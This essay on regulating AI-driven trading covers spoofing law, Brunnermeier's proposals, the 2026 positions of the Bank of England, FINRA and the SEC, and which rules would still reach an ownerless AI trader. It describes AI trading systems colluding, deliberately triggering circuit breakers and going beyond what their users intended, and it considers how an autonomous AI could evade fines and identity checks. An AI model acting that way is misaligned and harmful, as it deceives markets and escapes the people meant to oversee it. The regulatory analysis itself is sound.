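Manipulation cases often depend on intent. American law defines spoofing as making an offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts. A jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of this in 2015, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software that would act "like a decoy". If a program discovered the same trick after its owner told it only to make money, prosecutors would have no such instruction to use as evidence. They would have a better case if the owner noticed what the program was doing and left it running.

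European and British market-abuse rules cover orders that are likely to mislead other traders, whatever the trader intended. This makes them better suited to policing manipulation by AI than laws that require intent. They don't solve collusion, however, because a trader who merely buys less than usual isn't sending a false signal.

Brunnermeier suggests reversing the burden of proof and making firms liable for outcomes. In the earlier example, two colluding systems each buy 5,000 shares instead of 6,667 and make $556 more than they would by competing. If the authorities caught one case in ten, the fine would have to exceed $5,560 to make collusion unprofitable.

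Such cases are hard to recognise because a firm might also buy 5,000 shares if it was unsure of its forecast or wanted to limit its risk. It could perhaps defend itself by showing that its program trades just as cautiously against unfamiliar rivals, but that would require a reliable test. Without one, liability for outcomes could punish firms for honest caution and discourage them from trading at all.

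### Brunnermeier's other proposals

Brunnermeier also wants to make collusion harder to sustain. Batch auctions, random auction times and less precise public prices would make cheating harder to spot and punish quickly. In the two-system example, cheating moves the price from $11 to $11.25. If the exchange published prices only to the nearest dollar, the other system wouldn't see the change. If punishment came three rounds late, the cheater would gain $1,875 instead of $625, and the other system would have to punish it for four rounds instead of two.

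But managers and ordinary investors would also get less accurate prices. This might even encourage the kind of collusion that comes from overreacting to bad luck, because such collusion grows stronger when results are noisier.

Requiring firms to use varied AI designs might make coordination less likely. Brunnermeier bases this suggestion on Anand and colleagues' comparison of Q-learning programs and language models, which didn't test collusion. Supervisors would also need a way to find out which designs firms use.

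His main structural proposal is to split markets into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. People could still trade on the slow venue if the fast one failed, and human traders would keep their skills. But each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers, so spreads would probably be wider in normal times. It would also be hard to keep AI out of the slow venue, because a person can place an order that an AI system chose.

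Requiring a person to approve large trades would make someone responsible for them. The size threshold would have to apply to the combined value of a system's orders. Otherwise, a system that wanted $111 million of shares could place 111 orders of $1 million each. Brunnermeier points out that people who have to approve too many trades stop checking them, and that someone who can't understand a trade approves it blindly. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying it is unrealistic to rely on a human to check everything an agent does.

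Brunnermeier would also forbid releasing any AI model to the public until supervisors had a more capable one. The rule would help supervisors test products before people used them. But it wouldn't cover a model that a hedge fund built and kept for its own trading, and supervisors would probably have to get their stronger model from the companies they were supervising.

He has more doubts about emergency measures. **Circuit breakers**, which pause trading after a sharp price move, have helped contain past crashes by giving people time to work out what happened. But AI traders could trigger one deliberately to shut out rivals, or prepare to profit when trading resumes. Traders may also rush to sell before an expected pause, which makes the pause more likely. China's market-wide circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, closed the market for the day on two of its first four trading days,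 and the authorities then suspended it. Share prices might have fallen sharply even without the circuit breaker.

A kill switch would shut down AI trading altogether. Brunnermeier warns that this could leave firms holding risks they were about to offset, trigger demands that borrowers put up cash, and remove the market makers that everyone else trades with. If markets came to depend on AI, he argues, the switch would be an illusion because using it would do too much damage. A separate trading venue for humans would make the switch more credible. The Bank of England is nevertheless considering the idea, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

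Brunnermeier recommends that central banks use simple, strict rules, because traders can exploit the details of complicated ones. A drawback of simple rules is that they restrict safe borrowing as well as dangerous borrowing. He also argues that deliberate vagueness about rescues will stop working, because AI can find patterns in past decisions, and that only real randomness would prevent this.

The earlier fund averaged $40 million a year without rescues and $200 million with them. If a coin toss decided each rescue, the fund would average $120 million, so the benefit of relying on rescues would only be halved. Few officials would also be willing to let a market collapse because of a coin toss.

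### Where regulators stood in late 2026

The Bank of England had become more concerned about AI trading over the previous two years. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that AI traders might learn to collude illegally in ways people would struggle to detect. Kitco (2024) reports that he wanted firms to test such systems extensively against one another before using them. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Les Commons) reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets.

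Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech dated 11 November 2026 in the Bank of England's *Speeches* listing. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity.

The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed on 26 November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thought AI agents still had limited use in the most important financial functions, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. It was concerned that many agents could respond to the same information at once and move money faster than firms or regulators could react, even if every agent worked as intended.

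A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October asked financial firms how they used agents:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people make | 80% |
| To act within set restrictions | 46% |
| To act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| To act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control. The Bank of England is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. In April, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

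In the United States, attention has focused mainly on small investors. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may go beyond what their users intended and that their reasoning can be hard to check afterwards. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that FINRA also identified a risk of many agents making the same trades.

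The broker Robinhood let customers connect AI agents to share-trading accounts in May 2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Robinhood tells customers that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents, and that customers bear all the risk of the agents' trades.

On 23 June, seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent 13 questions about such services to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether a broker has fewer duties when a customer uses an outside agent. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding or order size, and whether Congress needed to pass new laws. They requested answers by 31 July and urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in investment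 software, which it had withdrawn in 2025.

Most of these concerns are about agents that lose their users' money or destabilise markets. Hall's warnings about collusion come closest to addressing the possibility that an agent might make too much money. No regulator mentioned here has proposed a limit on how much wealth an AI system can accumulate.

### What reaches an AI system acting for itself

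Many of these measures work by threatening a firm with a fine or the loss of its licence. If an AI system has no known owner, only some of them still work:

| Measure | Effect on a firm | Effect on an AI system with no known owner |
|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions | Remove most race profits | The same, on any exchange that uses them |
| Tax on trades | Reduces profit on every trade | The same, if the exchange or broker collects it |
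| Tax on income | Takes part of the profit | None, unless someone declares the income |
| Liability for outcomes | Makes collusion more expensive | Only the loss of assets that authorities can seize |
| Human approval of large trades | Makes someone responsible | None, unless a broker or exchange enforces it |
| Identity checks | Link trades to the firm | Keep it out, unless a person opens the account |

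Rules built into a market are therefore more useful against such a system than rules that depend on punishment. But they apply only in markets that adopt them, and firms and AI systems could trade elsewhere.

A trader with a good forecast would give up much of its profit by moving from a large market to a small, less regulated one. In the earlier calculation, a correct forecast of a 1 per cent price move earned about $370,000 in a share with $1 billion of daily trading. In a less regulated market with $100 million of daily trading and equally volatile prices, the best order would be a tenth as large and would earn $37,000. A firm that had to choose between the two would leave the larger market only if the rules there reduced its profit by more than nine tenths.

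This protection disappears if everyone else leaves too, as many investors did in Sweden. A tax makes this more likely because it gives ordinary investors a reason to follow the firm. Batch auctions that make trading cheaper encourage them to stay.

A firm can also move its legal address and keep trading in the same market. Hall has said that tighter bank rules since 2008 pushed risk-taking into less regulated hedge funds and money market funds outside Britain, according to Reuters' *Some UK bond market players look under-prepared for crisis, BoE policymaker warns*. Such a fund can still buy British government bonds and might benefit if the Bank of England rescued that market. The fund has to follow the trading venue's rules wherever it is based, but British limits on how much a bank can borrow don't apply to it.
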